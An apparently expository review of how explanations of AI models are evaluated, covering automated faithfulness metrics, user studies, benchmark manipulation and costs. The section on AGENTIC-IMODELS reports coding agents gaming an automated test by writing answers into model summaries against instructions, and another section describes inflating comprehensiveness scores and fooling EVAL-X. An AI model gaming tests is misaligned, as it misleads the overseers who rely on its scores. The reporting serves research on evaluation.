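NMI, or normalised mutual information, is 0 for two unrelated features and 1 if each determines the other. P₁ is the probability that the explained model gives the new class, and P₂ is the probability that a separately trained model gives it. d(new) is the average distance from x′ to the three nearest training cases in its new class, and d(other) is the same average for the nearest other class. T is the set of five features with the largest absolute SHAP values for x. S(T) is the sum of those absolute values, and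 S(C and T) is the sum for only the features in T that changed.

The trust score compares a counterfactual's distance from examples of another class with its distance from examples of its own class. Despite the name, it doesn't measure whether people trust an explanation. Suppose a counterfactual mushroom is in the class "edible". If its average distance is 2 from the nearest edible mushrooms and 3 from the nearest poisonous ones, its trust score is 3/2 = 1.5. A score below 1 would mean that it is closer to the poisonous ones.

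Each participant saw 12 explanations, shown as tables with the changed features highlighted. For each one, they rated on a four-point scale whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Answers to the five questions were so similar that the researchers averaged them into one quality score per explanation.

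Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with this quality score (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). This correlation would stay significant after a simple correction for testing seven metrics, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007. But it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

Some correlations within individual datasets were stronger than the overall ones. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several of the ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. In the obesity dataset, diversity, trust score and completeness had positive correlations, from 0.37 to 0.52. The opposite signs for diversity help explain why its overall correlation was close to zero. In the heart disease dataset, no correlation was significant.

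Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred few, small changes to the mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations of obesity. They suggest that the number of classes may be one reason, since the obesity dataset had seven and the others two. However, the rating scale they describe runs from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a lower number is a better rating. Their interpretation is right only if they reversed the scale before computing the correlations, which they don't mention doing. If they didn't, every preference would be the opposite of what they report, including the one for a high trust score. Either way, the correlations are weak overall and inconsistent between datasets.

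The study also tested whether several metrics together could predict the ratings. It tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five types of statistical model, and measured R² on explanations held out from training. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average rating, and a negative value is worse. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the most successful type. In the study's detailed example, which predicted satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best R² was 0.33, with three metrics. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

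These results are less conclusive than they look, because each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations. A model that learns the effects of seven metrics from about 20 examples will often fail even if the metrics contain useful information. The best of the 127 combinations of metrics is also likely to look good partly by luck. The researchers calculated that, within one dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50 or an R² of 0.40. Detecting an R² of 0.15 would have taken about 89 explanations per dataset. The study is good evidence that no metric closely tracks these ratings across all three datasets, but it can't rule out modest relationships.

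Two other features of the design may have made the correlations smaller. Participants often disagreed, and even their averaged ratings were only modestly reliable. If half the variation in the averaged ratings were noise, a metric that measured perceived quality perfectly would correlate with them at only about 0.71. A single method also produced all the counterfactuals, so they may have differed less than counterfactuals from several competing methods would.

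The study is evidence against using these metrics to predict how satisfied lay people will be, but not against using them as proxies for faithfulness, partly because people's ratings can themselves be misleading. A program had already confirmed that every counterfactual in the study changed the model's output, so each was true of the model regardless of how people rated it. The participants also didn't try to act on any of the counterfactuals, so their ratings can't show whether one with fewer changes is easier to act on.

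In 2022, Schuff and colleagues reported a similar mismatch for systems that answer questions and select sentences from a text as their reasons. The usual proxy score measures how well the selected sentences match those that human annotators marked in advance. In a study with online participants, these scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations, even though the reference sentences were also chosen by people. Marking the right sentences is a different task from deciding whether to believe an answer, and annotators may leave out something a user needs.

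### Agreement with what people can do

Other studies have compared automated scores with people's performance, which is better evidence of usefulness than people's ratings. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues asked people to decide whether an image classifier's answers were correct, with the help of heat maps or other information. Overall, heat maps helped no more than similar photographs from the training data. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who worked with heat maps and the classifier did worse than the classifier alone. The heat maps' scores on automated metrics correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier performed together.

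In a 2022 study by Colin and colleagues, which Mucsányi and colleagues discuss, faithfulness scores were also poor predictors of how much explanations helped participants predict a classifier's output. This is evidence against using those scores to choose explanations meant to help people predict what a model will do.

Neither study shows that the faithfulness scores were wrong about the classifiers. A heat map can correctly show which part of an image a classifier used without showing which feature of that part mattered. If a classifier tells two dog breeds apart by fur texture, a faithful map may highlight the dog's whole body, and a person would learn from it only that the classifier used the dog's body.

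## Are automated metrics more objective than human judgement?

An automated metric can be objective in one sense, giving the same score every time, and still reflect its designer's preferences or measure the wrong quality. Many researchers nonetheless call automated metrics objective and human judgement subjective. Dembinsky and colleagues, for instance, list objectivity among the advantages of evaluation without people. The claim is strongest for faithfulness, because people can seldom see how a model reached its output.

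### The argument for leaving people out

When Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests in 2018, they argued that leaving people out of the evaluation makes it a fairer reflection of how the classifier makes its decisions, and they described their tests as "objective (free from human bias)". Researchers at the time often scored a heat map by checking whether it matched a box that people had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues gave the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier relies partly on the road, a correct heat map will highlight the road but lose marks because the road lies outside the box.

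Jacovi and Goldberg went further in 2020 and advised researchers not to use human judgement at all when they evaluate faithfulness. The combined argument has four steps:

1. Faithfulness depends on the model, whatever people think of the explanation.
2. People can't see what the model does. Anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation.
3. People who rate an explanation therefore compare it with their own view of the problem, so their ratings measure plausibility.
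4. A computation on the model, such as deleting the road and running the classifier again, depends on the model's behaviour and not on anyone's view.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject answer keys written by people, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too. If a model wrongly classes a favourable review as negative, the words a reader would mark as favourable can't explain the error. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing explanation that misrepresents the model may be the worst outcome, because the judge will believe it.

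Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the third step with two heat maps for a photograph that a model classes as a bird. One map highlights the bird and the other highlights the background. In a simplified form, there are four possibilities:

| | The explanation is faithful | The explanation is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the bird | Map highlights the bird | Map highlights the background |
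| The model relies on the background | Map highlights the background | Map highlights the bird |

A viewer sees only the map, and each map fits two of the four cases. The strange map could come from a bad model or a bad explanation, so the viewer may distrust a good model. The sensible map could come from a bad model and a bad explanation whose errors cancel out, so the viewer may trust a bad model. A program can help separate the cases by deleting the bird and checking whether the output changes.

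The first three steps are a good reason not to treat ratings as evidence of faithfulness, although the second has exceptions. A person can follow a small decision tree and check an explanation against it, and a researcher who planted a word in the training data knows what the model should rely on. The fourth step is weaker, since a computation can depend on the model and still measure something other than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim otherwise, and they point out that deletion tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. This assumption, which they say they don't necessarily endorse, fails whenever two words are redundant.

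### Evidence that people misjudge models

Evidence for the second step comes from Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg's *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). They had two open language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, write out their reasoning on 15 school maths problems. To find which sentences depended on which, they removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed one.

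The researchers then showed 80 people with university degrees a series of 50 questions. Each question marked a sentence in the reasoning and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick which of the four would change the marked sentence if it were removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

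One problem concerned a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". One of the four options restated this length, but the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The restatement was probably unnecessary because the original problem also gave the length.

This answer key comes from a removal test, so it may miss sentences that repeat each other's information. But the participants knew the question was about removal and saw what the marked sentence would change to, so the study is good evidence that people can't tell how a model uses its written reasoning just by reading it.

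People's ratings can also depend on how an explanation looks. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) had 200 people rate heat maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with how well each map matched the animal's outline and the areas that other people had marked as most representative. No participant rated any map below 3, although several maps matched both badly. Participants minded less when a map highlighted the background than when it missed part of the animal. They also rated LIME's blocky maps differently from Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the maps' match with the marked areas did not explain the difference. The researchers call these differences biases, but their standard also came from people, so the study can't show whether the ratings were wrong about the classifier.

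Nauta and colleagues report that, according to several authors, participants in user studies favour simple explanations that match their expectations over ones that describe the model more accurately.

### Ratings, simplified tasks and real decisions

Ratings can also mislead about usefulness, as Buçinca and colleagues found in their experiments with photographs of meals. A simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and was right about 18 of 24 photographs. It explained half of its judgements by showing four similar plates and the other half by listing the main ingredients.

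In the simplified task, 183 participants predicted the system's decisions and were also told the true fat content. In the real task, 102 participants judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw the system's recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: predicted the system correctly | 64% | 64% |
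| Simplified task: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: trusted this explanation more | 35% | 65% |
| Real task: correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Explanations did help in the real task, where people were right 46% of the time without the system, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with explanations as well. But results from the simplified task did not show that similar plates would help people catch the system's errors, and people's preferences in that task were the reverse of those in the real one. Ratings from the real task were no better a guide, because people preferred and trusted the explanation with which they caught fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

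They suggest that the difference is due to mental effort. Participants in the simplified task had to study the explanations to answer, and preferred the type that took less thought. In the real task, people could accept a recommendation without examining the explanation. A third study supports this, though it had only 11 participants. They did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred similar plates, as most people had in the simplified task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

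None of this is a reason to prefer automated metrics. Buçinca and colleagues simulated the system, so there was no trained model that the explanations could misrepresent. An automated metric, which involves no people, is even further from a real decision than their simplified task was. People's accuracy on the real task showed which explanation was more useful.

### Three meanings of "objective"

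Authors use "objective" in conflicting ways, including in research on reinforcement learning, where a system called an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reserves the word for assessment without human feedback, based only on outputs such as the agent's actions and rewards. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to measures of what people do with an explanation rather than what they say about it.

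An objective measure could have any of three properties:

- **Repeatable:** it gives the same result every time for the same explanation.
- **Impartial:** its result does not depend on anyone's opinions.
- **Valid:** it measures the quality it is meant to measure.

The clearest advantage of automated metrics is repeatability. Mohseni and colleagues point out that a person can't unlearn a study and take part again, whereas a program can start afresh each time. But the score will repeat exactly only if the researcher fixes the settings and the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Infidelity makes random changes to the input, and ROAR trains new networks whose results vary from run to run. Levy and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely next word, so that a sentence could change only because an earlier sentence had been removed.

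Automated metrics are only partly impartial. No rater's opinion affects the score while the program runs, but the metric's designers have already chosen what to remove from the input, what to replace it with and how to combine the results. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that each way of removing pixels has advantages and drawbacks. They started the insertion test from a blurred image partly because this gave every method a higher score. Designers may also have an interest in the outcome. According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, researchers introduced many metrics as by-products of new explanation methods, to show those methods' advantages.

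Automating a metric does not make it valid. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tested whether five established metrics, all equally automatic, gave better scores to intact explanations than to deliberately degraded copies. Two reliably favoured the intact explanations, one failed in the most important case, and two tended to favour the degraded copies. The paper warns that benchmarks often report complexity and sparseness scores as if a better score meant a better explanation, when its results suggest the reverse. It acknowledges that degrading the explanations in a different way might change how the metrics rank.

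### Choosing settings that favour a method

A researcher who wants a particular method to score best can look for settings that favour it. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how far a researcher could take this using only settings based on common practice. They ran a deletion test on three attribution methods: a map of the model's sensitivity to each pixel, an approximate form of SHAP, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. They varied the number of pixels removed at each step, the replacement (blur or one of two kinds of noise), and whether to rescale the attributions first, which gave 18 combinations.

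The table shows the results for chest X-rays from a pneumonia dataset. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Settings | LRP | Sensitivity map | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the sensitivity map | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

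Any of the methods can come first, depending on the settings. A reader who saw only one of these rows would have no reason to suspect manipulation, because other papers use the same settings. Manipulating the settings had less effect on the other datasets. On ImageNet photographs, the sensitivity map stayed ahead in every comparison, although its lead over SHAP shrank from about 3% to less than 1%.

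Comparing a new score with a published one is even riskier. Wickstrøm and colleagues lowered the score for LRP on handwritten digits from 25.20 to 7.86 just by changing the settings. An author who compared 7.86 with another method's published score could report a large improvement even though the explanations had not changed.

### Raising a score without improving the explanation

Someone who controls the model can go further. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised comprehensiveness scores without changing the model's predictions or the explanations. This worked because a text with missing words is easy to recognise. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

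They added a second model, which detects whether a text is complete, contains only the explanation's words, or lacks those words. Complete texts go to the original classifier. If a text lacks the explanation's words, the program sets the probability of the predicted class to zero. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for a full review and 0.4 for the review without the explanation's words. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With the added model, it becomes 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, the highest possible value for that review.

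The table shows average comprehensiveness on film reviews. Higher scores are better. The attention method uses the weights a language model gives to words when it combines them.

| Explanation | Original model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words from the manipulated model scored well above LIME's explanations of the original model. This is a serious problem for an auditor who evaluates a company's model with a test the company knows about. It matters much less to a researcher comparing explanation methods on one unaltered model, because the methods can't change how the model responds.

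Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a test intended to catch explanations that merely encode the prediction. EVAL-X is a separate model that predicts the correct class from the explanation's words alone. For each explanation, the researchers picked the words in the review that were most typical of the predicted class in the training data, ignoring how the classifier had reached its prediction. With ten such words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass.

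### Safeguards

Researchers can commit to their settings before they see any results, as Levy and colleagues did when they registered the design and analysis of their study. This would stop an author from trying all 18 combinations and reporting the best. An author who already knew which settings favoured a method could still register those. Pham and colleagues showed that a method tends to win when the metric removes words the way the method does, so an author could also register a biased test in good faith.

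Wickstrøm and colleagues instead propose ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks, so that a method can't win through one lucky setting. In their experiments, LRP came first with 0.29 (0 is best), while SHAP got 0.31 and the sensitivity map 0.41. However, this approach takes a lot of computation, someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable, and a method's rank depends on which other methods are in the comparison. They also suggest a public database of results obtained with standard software, which would make an unusual choice of settings easier to notice.

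Another safeguard is to use several metrics, ideally ones with different weaknesses. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test different claims and can rank explanations in opposite orders, but both involve texts with missing words, so the same manipulation works on both. Hsia and colleagues scored sufficiency so that higher is better, so the two scores can add up to at most 1. Manipulation raised the total for attention on film reviews from 0.07 to 0.80.

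An outside body could also keep part of the test secret. Secret examples prevent an author from tuning a method to particular cases, but they would not have stopped Hsia and colleagues, whose added model worked on reviews outside its training data. A secret evaluator is not fully safe either. The researchers trained four imitations of EVAL-X on the same data and chose words by a majority vote among them. Explanations of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) chosen this way passed the real EVAL-X. A secret test would offer more protection if the method of altering the input were also secret and hard to guess.

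These safeguards make a metric more impartial, but they can't make it valid. A researcher can register an invalid metric in advance, run it under every setting and keep it secret.

### Measuring people by what they do

Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024), in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?*, conclude that human assessment is necessary until metrics match human opinion. They built a method called SHAPE, which covers random parts of a photograph and gives a pixel high importance if the predicted class becomes less probable when that pixel is hidden. Most of SHAPE's heat maps are scattered blotches that people can't interpret. Yet on one standard classifier, SHAPE scored better than Grad-CAM on both insertion (0.771 against 0.684, where higher is better) and deletion (0.104 against 0.223, where lower is better).

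Jacovi and Goldberg's argument suggests instead that the blotches might be faithful to a classifier that works in a way people find strange, and that a metric that matched human opinion would measure plausibility. SHAPE's scores are not good evidence of faithfulness either. The method works much like the deletion test and hides about 90% of each photograph at a time, so both the maps and the scores may reflect how the classifier reacts to unfamiliar images. The experiment does show that an explanation can score very well and still be useless to a person.

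Gyevnar and Towers build their case on usefulness. They argue that explanations are for people: a good one teaches them when to trust an agent and when to contest its decisions. Researchers should therefore test whether an explanation changes what people do. Gyevnar and Towers do not want to rely on ratings alone, which can vary with who the participants are and how a question is worded. Instead, they recommend measures of behaviour such as these:

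| Measure | What the researcher records | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Whether people predict what the agent will do next | The explanation can't mention the action, and one action reveals little about a long plan |
| Goal | Whether people pick the agent's goal from a list | Researchers must train an agent for each goal |
| Counterfactual | Whether people find a change that would alter the action | A counterfactual explanation gives away the answer |
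| Joint task | How well people and agents do together | They may succeed without the explanation |
| Time | How long people take | The times vary a great deal for other reasons |

They also advise researchers to include a group that sees no explanation, to find out how well people do without one.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the goal measure with 100 people. Four agents played the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each trained for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Participants saw a moment in the game with an explanation and had to identify the agent's goal.

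| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Heat map | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation and how easily they could identify the goal did not correlate with their accuracy. With the sentence about the next action, more confident people were right less often. A researcher relying on ratings would have learned little about which explanation worked.

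These results need caution because the study had no group without explanations, and the picture of the game may itself have contained clues. Accuracy with the reward forecast came mainly from one goal, losing a life, which people could recognise because it was the only one with negative rewards. The experimenters' choice of goals therefore affected the result, just as the choice of replacement affects a deletion test. Buçinca and colleagues found that changing the task can also reverse which explanation people prefer.

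People's behaviour also can't show whether an explanation is faithful. For all four goals, people who saw the heat map most often chose the same wrong answer. The map may have misrepresented what the agent relied on, or it may have been accurate and people misread it because they themselves would have looked at other parts of the screen. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using people's performance as evidence of faithfulness, since an unfaithful explanation can also help people.

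Mohseni and colleagues' benchmark combines human judgement with repeatable scoring. Ten people marked the most representative areas or words in each of 1,100 photographs and 400 texts, and a program can compare any new explanation with their marks. For living things, people often marked the face, so the benchmark gives more credit for a cat's face than for its back. Its scores correlated with people's ratings of heat maps at 0.43, compared with 0.27 for scores based on the animal's outline. The researchers call the benchmark objective, but its scores still depend on the opinions of the people who made the marks. The researchers also state that it doesn't measure faithfulness to the model, and they assume the explanations it scores are already faithful.

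## When to use automated metrics and when to use people

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation without people appropriate when earlier studies with people have validated the proxy, when the explanation method is still immature, or when an experiment with people would be unethical. Only validation gives any evidence that a good score means a good explanation. The other two are only reasons to delay or avoid a human study.

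Lage and colleagues found that new concepts in a rule set slow readers down. A researcher whose algorithm finds equally accurate rules with fewer new concepts can cite this result, instead of running a new study, to argue that people will probably follow the rules faster. The argument is weaker if the rules or the readers differ much from those in the experiments. Researchers can also rely on a metric when they improve the accuracy of a kind of model that people are already known to understand, such as a small decision tree. As long as the tree stays the same size, they only need to measure accuracy.

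When a method is immature, a human study can mislead its developers. Nauta and colleagues cite an argument from usability research that testing a design with users too early can kill a creative idea or promote a poor one. Volunteers may reject a prototype because it is slow and its labels are confusing, even if its explanations are good.

Ethical objections usually rule out a particular experiment, not every study with people. A bank can't give real applicants false reasons for refusing them just to measure the harm, but it could show such reasons to volunteers who know the cases are invented. Nauta and colleagues also report criticism that the online platforms supplying most participants are largely unregulated and pay poorly. Researchers can address part of that criticism by paying more.

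The evaluation also has to match the claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim compare a mismatch between the two to a paper about reliability that reports only accuracy. A removal test can support a team's claim that its explainer identifies the entries a credit model relies on, but not a claim that the explainer helps loan officers spot the model's mistakes.

Metrics are also faster than human studies. Qi and colleagues, in a 2019 paper quoted by Nauta and colleagues, point out that simple changes of settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than human studies can evaluate. For example, an explainer with four settings and six options for each has 1,296 versions. Metrics can help find the few that merit a human study.

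### Shared benchmarks

Automated metrics suit benchmarking well because a program can score a new explanation method and older published ones in the same way. Human judgements are harder to compare over time because the participants in an old study are no longer available, and new participants may judge differently.

A fair comparison needs the same data and trained models for every method, because an explainer can look better just by explaining an easier model. The organisers should run each method's code themselves, so that they can test it on cases its author has never seen. They should keep those cases and any answer keys secret, and record the settings and software version so that others can reproduce the scores.

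*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform with this design. A user picks a dataset and downloads the training data, a trained model and a code template. The platform runs the submitted code in an isolated environment on test images the user never receives, and compares the explanations with a hidden answer key. It then puts the scores on a leaderboard next to those of up to 16 existing methods. Most of the data come from XAI-TRIS, the collection of planted T and L shapes. The plans also include brain scans with artificial lesions.

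One of EXACT's scores is precision. If a shape covers 256 pixels and 192 of an explanation's top 256 pixels fall on it, precision is 0.75. But if a model uses only half of the shape, a perfect explanation would highlight those 128 pixels and give zero to all the others, and its precision could be as low as 0.5. The share of the total attribution that falls on the shape, which EXACT also reports, would still be 1.

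Hiding the test images doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. Anyone who knows that the answer is always a T or an L could submit a program that finds such shapes and ignores the model. The organisers could catch this by also running each submission on a model with random weights.

*OpenXAI* (2022) also offers public leaderboards and lets users add their own methods. Its datasets are public, so an author can tune a method to them before submitting it. *Quantus* is a software toolkit rather than a contest. Users supply their own model and data and choose from more than 35 metrics. They can also use it to test how changing a single setting, such as what replaces removed pixels, alters the ranking of methods.

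Clark and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely on faithfulness and robustness metrics, because these metrics can reward an explanation for highlighting suppressor variables, which help a model predict the answer but are not themselves related to it. Their own benchmark, EXACT, penalises an explanation that highlights a suppressor even if the model relied on it, which is a problem for someone who wants to know what the model used. The two kinds of benchmark can rank the same methods differently, so a user needs to know which kind a leaderboard is based on before using it to choose a method.

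Relying on a single metric is risky. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compare 17 explanation methods in a large benchmark and warn that studies using only one or a few metrics invite selection bias and overlook disagreements among metrics.

Scores can be hard to reproduce, even with public software. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* lists the changes to the Quantus toolkit. Version 0.3.0 changed the default way of rescaling attributions, so the same command could give different scores before and after the update. Before version 0.2.0, the program could ignore a mistyped setting without warning. For version 0.6.0, the developers rewrote five metrics to run faster and compared the new scores with the old ones over 30 random runs. For metrics with a random element, statistical tests showed strong agreement in more than 90% of cases. Readers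 therefore need the version number to interpret or reproduce a Quantus score reported in a paper.

Quantus is the only one of the three with clear signs of recent maintenance. According to Ecosyste.ms, version 0.6.0 came out in July 2025 and was still the newest in late May 2026. OpenXAI began with only tabular data, and its developers promised to add text and images. EXACT was an early prototype in 2024, and its developers planned to host it at Germany's national metrology institute. EXACT's main dataset was changed as late as May 2025. A researcher who plans to rely on the OpenXAI or EXACT leaderboard should first check that it still accepts submissions.

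### Developing models against an automated test

Fast development is the other natural use of automated metrics. An extreme example is *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, May 2026), in which AI systems invented new kinds of readable model, guided by an automated readability test. The intended readers were also AI systems. Language models now carry out data analysis by themselves, but the usual tools produce charts and summaries meant for people.

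The inventor is a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs on its own. It edits a file that defines a type of prediction model and how the model prints a text summary of itself. A program then measures how accurately the model predicts on 65 datasets and how well another language model answers questions from the summary. The agent receives both scores and tries another idea, typically repeating this cycle 50 to 200 times.

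Singh and colleagues wrote 200 test questions, used 43 during development and held back the other 157. A question is graded in four steps:

1. A program generates artificial data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with a third feature x₂ that has no effect.
2. It fits the model to the data, and the model prints its summary, for example y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.
3. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, receives only this summary and a question.
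4. The program compares the reply with the correct answer, allows a small numerical error, and records a pass or a fail.

One question might be what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0. The answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. A harder question might be which value of x₀ would give 8.95, again with the other features at 0. The reader has to work backwards to get (8.95 − 0.01) / 2.98 = 3. The summary contains everything needed for both, but GPT-4o often failed at the second kind. Over all the models, it named the most important feature correctly 97% of the time but passed the development test on working backwards in a simple formula 25% of the time. The score therefore measures both whether the information is in the summary and how easily GPT-4o can use it.

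The researchers ran the process nine times with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and got 467 working models. They compared these with 16 existing types of model. To measure how well the models predicted, they ranked all of them on each dataset, averaged the ranks and rescaled them so that 0 is best and 1 is worst.

| Model | Prediction rank | Held-out questions passed |
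|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (existing) | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM (new) | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (new) | 0.36 | 80% |
| HingeGAM (new) | 0.49 | 78% |

TabPFN, a large pretrained network, predicted best of the existing models but was nearly unreadable. The most readable existing models, such as ordinary linear regression, passed up to 69% of the questions but ranked between 0.60 and 0.82 on prediction. Several of the new models combined prediction and readability better than any existing model in the comparison.

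### Cheating on the test and hiding part of the model

The instructions prohibited the coding agent from writing answers to the test questions into the summaries, but some of the models' summaries contained them anyway. These models passed many of the 43 development questions but far fewer of the 157 held-out ones, and when Singh and colleagues read the summaries, they often found answers to the development questions. Codex at its highest effort setting produced the most conspicuous cases. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. A researcher who looked only at the development scores would have picked some of these models as the best.

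Singh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the development and held-out scores after excluding the suspicious models. This somewhat overstates the agreement, since they removed the models on which the two scores disagreed most. They suggest letting future agents access the tests only through an interface that hides the questions and answers.

A held-out test can miss a subtler problem, which is that a model's printed summary can misdescribe how the model makes predictions. HingeEBM first fits a formula whose slope can change at certain points, then adds a more complex model to correct the remaining errors if they are large enough. The printed summary shows only a straight-line version of the formula. In one example, Singh and colleagues generated data in which the outcome rises by 1.5 for each unit of x₂ above zero but by only 0.3 below zero. The summary gave a single slope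 of 1.54, so someone using it to predict the effect of moving x₂ from −2 to −1 would expect a rise about five times too large. The summary was also headed "Ridge Regression", which is a different and much simpler method.

Some of these gaps lower the score on the questions, because the program often compares the reader's reply with the full model's prediction. But the questions use simple artificial data, while the prediction rank comes from the 65 datasets, where the hidden stage may contribute far more to the predictions. HingeEBM's two good scores may therefore reflect a readable formula on the artificial data and an accurate but largely hidden model on the 65 datasets. Anyone who wants to use such a model can check in seconds how much is hidden by comparing the printed formula's predictions with the full model's on their own data.

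### Whether the test score predicts usefulness

Singh and colleagues also tested the new models in complete data analyses using BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an expert analysis. Four AI systems answered the questions with standard tools and then with a package of ten of the new models. GPT-4o compared each analysis with the experts' and graded it from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

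| AI system | Standard tools | With the new models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

The weaker systems gained most. In a control experiment, the researchers used the same wording to recommend one of two established packages of readable models. This made almost no difference to the two Copilot systems and improved Codex by about 3%, so the gains came mainly from the new models, not the recommendation. On a mortgage dataset, for example, the new models' summaries made it easier to see that gender had a small effect on lending decisions.

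This is good evidence that the package helps AI systems analyse data. It is weaker evidence for the readability score, because the experiment compared having the package with not having it. To show whether a better score leads to a better analysis, it would have had to compare models with high and low scores. GPT-4o was also the reader during development and the judge on BLADE, so the new models may be partly tailored to it. However, scores from two other language models correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85. The scores themselves did change with the reader. One existing type of model scored 53% with GPT-4o but 15% with GPT-5.4. When the summary lacked the information, GPT-5.4 more often declined to answer, while GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly.

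Singh and colleagues leave open whether people find the new models readable, and nobody has tested it. There is reason to expect people to differ from language models. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model with one curve per feature, has long printed tables and scored poorly with language models. But a loan officer would normally see the curves as charts, which may be easy to read. If a bank used this score to choose models for its staff, it could reject one they would have understood well.

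### What the evaluations cost

Money alone is a poor reason never to ask people to judge explanations. For their study of counterfactual explanations, Liedeker and colleagues paid 167 participants £2.75 each, and the median participant took 15 minutes. That comes to £459 for 85 explanations with about 24 sets of ratings each, or about £5.40 per explanation, before the recruitment platform's fees and the researchers' time. A study with 89 explanations per dataset, enough to detect the weaker relationships that this one could have missed, would cost about £1,440 in payments to participants.

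Human evaluation becomes too expensive when a team wants to test every version of a method. Rating 30 explanations from each of 200 versions would cost about £32,000. Scoring all 467 of Singh and colleagues' models on the 157 held-out questions takes 73,319 answers. If a person needed only 30 seconds for each answer, the work would take 611 hours and cost about £6,700 at the pay rate in the counterfactual study. With 24 people per question, it would cost about £161,000.

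A language model uses about 1,050 tokens to read and answer one of these questions, so the whole set takes about 77 million tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million, that is $231, or about 50 cents for each model. Singh and colleagues estimate that someone could repeat the Claude Code part of the development work with three months of a $100 subscription. This leaves out the separate cost of GPT-4o's answers and the cost of the researchers, which is the largest item in most research budgets. The researchers had to write 200 questions and then find out which models were cheating.

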